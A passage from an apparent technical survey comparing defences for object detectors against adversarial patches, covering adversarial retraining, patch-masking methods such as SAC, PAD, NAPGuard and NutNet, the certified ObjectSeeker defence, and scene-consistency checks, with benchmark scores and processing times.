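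PBCAT has no results for YOLO, the detector family used in most of the patch attacks, because no robust versions of YOLO's custom backbones were available. Bayer and colleagues used a simpler method to harden YOLOv10. They computed patches on the detector, retrained it on images with those patches placed on about a quarter of the people, computed new patches on the retrained detector, and repeated the cycle up to five times. AP for people on clean images started at 0.59 and fell by at most 0.01.

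New patches computed on the hardened detectors still worked, so the training only partly restored performance. When each round used a single new patch, AP was on average 0.10 lower than with plain grey squares. This understates the effect on a person wearing a patch, because the test put patches on only half of the people. Keeping the patches from earlier rounds in the training set made the detectors more robust. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to compute, which limits how many a developer can use. PBCAT avoids this long computation by updating its perturbations during training instead of relying on a few finished patches.

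### Finding and masking patches

Other defences leave the detector unchanged and try to remove the patch before detection. Segment and Complete (SAC) marks pixels that seem to belong to a patch, extends them to a complete shape and blanks it out. PAD uses a large segmentation model to find regions whose content doesn't match their surroundings. NAPGuard is a detector trained to find patches. NutNet uses a generative model to find regions unlike those in ordinary images.

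*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compares these and seven other defences. The first two score columns show AP for people at an IoU of 0.5, with one T-SEA patch. The third is an average over eleven detectors and many patches that hide people. The attackers had the detectors' weights but did not take the defences into account.

| Defence | YOLOv3, T-SEA | Faster R-CNN, T-SEA | All hiding patches | Time per image |
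|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20 | 43.67 | 30.74 | – |
| SAC | 61.92 | 67.35 | 60.88 | 44 ms |
| PAD | 86.57 | 84.74 | 76.12 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 87.37 | 85.92 | 75.94 | about 0.5 s |
| NutNet | 87.42 | 86.12 | 76.53 | 71 ms |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16 | 71.45 | – | – |

NutNet has the best average and a short processing time, while PAD is far too slow for live video. Video at 30 frames per second allows 33 ms per frame, so even SAC would need faster hardware than the benchmark used.

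A defence can work well without locating the patch precisely. In a separate test on T-SEA patches, PAD raised AP from 36.57 to 73.55, even though its masks covered so much of the background that their overlap score was only 24%. But masking too much can do harm: in tests with printed patches, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and masked them, and several defences that had scored lower in the digital tests outperformed it.

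Natural-looking patches are weak even against undefended detectors. Under one kind, GNAP, these detectors still had an AP of 73.48, so defences had less AP to recover. The benchmark also reports that defences fail against natural-looking patches, since AP barely improves, but with PAD the AP was higher under GNAP (83.15) than under T-SEA.

A more serious weakness is that these defences can overfit to the patches in their training data, much as a patch overfits to its surrogate. With SAC, the detector's AP under AdvCloak patches was only 4.17. Retraining SAC on a larger and more varied collection raised this AP to 71.29, although the collection contained no AdvCloak patches. The same retraining raised AP under T-SEA patches from 51.82 to 71.61, but the collection did include T-SEA patches.

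The main advantage of masking is that it largely preserves accuracy on clean images. In the tests by Li, Zhu and colleagues, SAC left the clean AP of Faster R-CNN at 96.2 and NAPGuard lowered it only to 96.1. Jedi, which looks for regions with unusually high entropy, lowered it to 92.3.

Adaptive attacks change how the defences rank. In the benchmark, they easily defeated SAC, while PAD remained fairly robust. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that SAC and Jedi kept part of their benefit against an adaptive AdvPatch attack, with APs of 57.1 and 64.4, but both scored well below PBCAT. All the masking defences they tested failed almost completely against adaptive clothing textures.

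The benchmark attributes PAD's resistance to its complex segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to compute. Such resistance is weak evidence of security, because a better attack may overcome the difficulty. For example, Li, Chen and Hu found that AARD, an adversarial training method reported to be robust, did no better than an ordinary detector under their stronger adaptive attack.

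None of these comparisons shows how well masking works against attention redistribution. The benchmark leaves patterns printed on clothes or cars to future work, and a camouflage that covers a whole vehicle has no separate patch to remove.

### Guarantees for a stated patch size

Certified defences aim to prove that no patch within stated limits can hide an object, whatever its pixels look like. ObjectSeeker draws several vertical and horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it masks everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest, then it combines the detections from all the masked images. A patch cannot hide an object if at least one mask covers the entire patch and the detector still finds the object. The guarantee holds for an object if this is true for every position the patch could take.

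If a person is 300 pixels tall and has a 40-pixel patch in the middle, masking everything from the top of the patch downwards leaves the upper 130 pixels, or 43% of the person's height. The detector has to recognise the person from that part, or from what another line leaves visible. A larger patch leaves less of the person visible, and a texture that covers the whole body leaves nothing, so the guarantee can't extend to full clothing or vehicle camouflage.

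The benchmark used 30 lines in each direction, which means 120 extra detector runs per image if the defence masks both sides of each line in turn. The computation required also rises steeply with the number of patches the guarantee has to cover. On clean images, the extra runs can produce spurious boxes around partly masked objects, which ObjectSeeker is designed to filter out by their overlap with the original detections.

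In the T-SEA test, ObjectSeeker scored about 15 to 18 points lower than NutNet. The comparison favours NutNet because the attack was not adapted to the defences. A valid ObjectSeeker certificate would hold just as well against an adaptive attack, but only for objects that meet its conditions, and an average AP does not measure how many do. Li, Chen and Hu note that certified methods for detectors so far work against perturbations of the whole image only when the changes are tiny.

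### Checking whether objects fit the scene

A system can also check whether the detected objects plausibly belong together. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (Cai, Rane and colleagues, 2022) describes a check that flags an image if any two of the detected labels never appeared together in a training image. Suppose an attack on a photograph of a crosswalk and a stop sign makes the detector label the crosswalk as a boat. If no training image contains both a boat and a stop sign, the check flags the result.

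The check leaves the detector's output unchanged and takes very little computation, since ten different labels require only 45 comparisons. Every correctly labelled training image passes, but a new photograph causes a false alarm if it shows objects that never appeared together in the training images. A stricter version also rejects pairs that appeared together only a few times, which catches more attacks but can reject some training images.

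Cai and colleagues then tested attacks that took the check into account but did not query the target detector. These attacks fooled the combined system much more often than attacks that ignored the scene.

The check also cannot detect an attack that only hides objects. Removing a label from a list whose pairs are all acceptable leaves only acceptable pairs, so hiding the person in the example leaves a crosswalk and a stop sign and raises no alarm. Most of the patches and camouflage patterns above are designed to hide people or vehicles. Catching them would require rules about which objects should be present. The same counts could supply such rules because they show how often one label accompanies another, but the rules could raise false alarms on normal scenes, such as a crosswalk with nobody on it.
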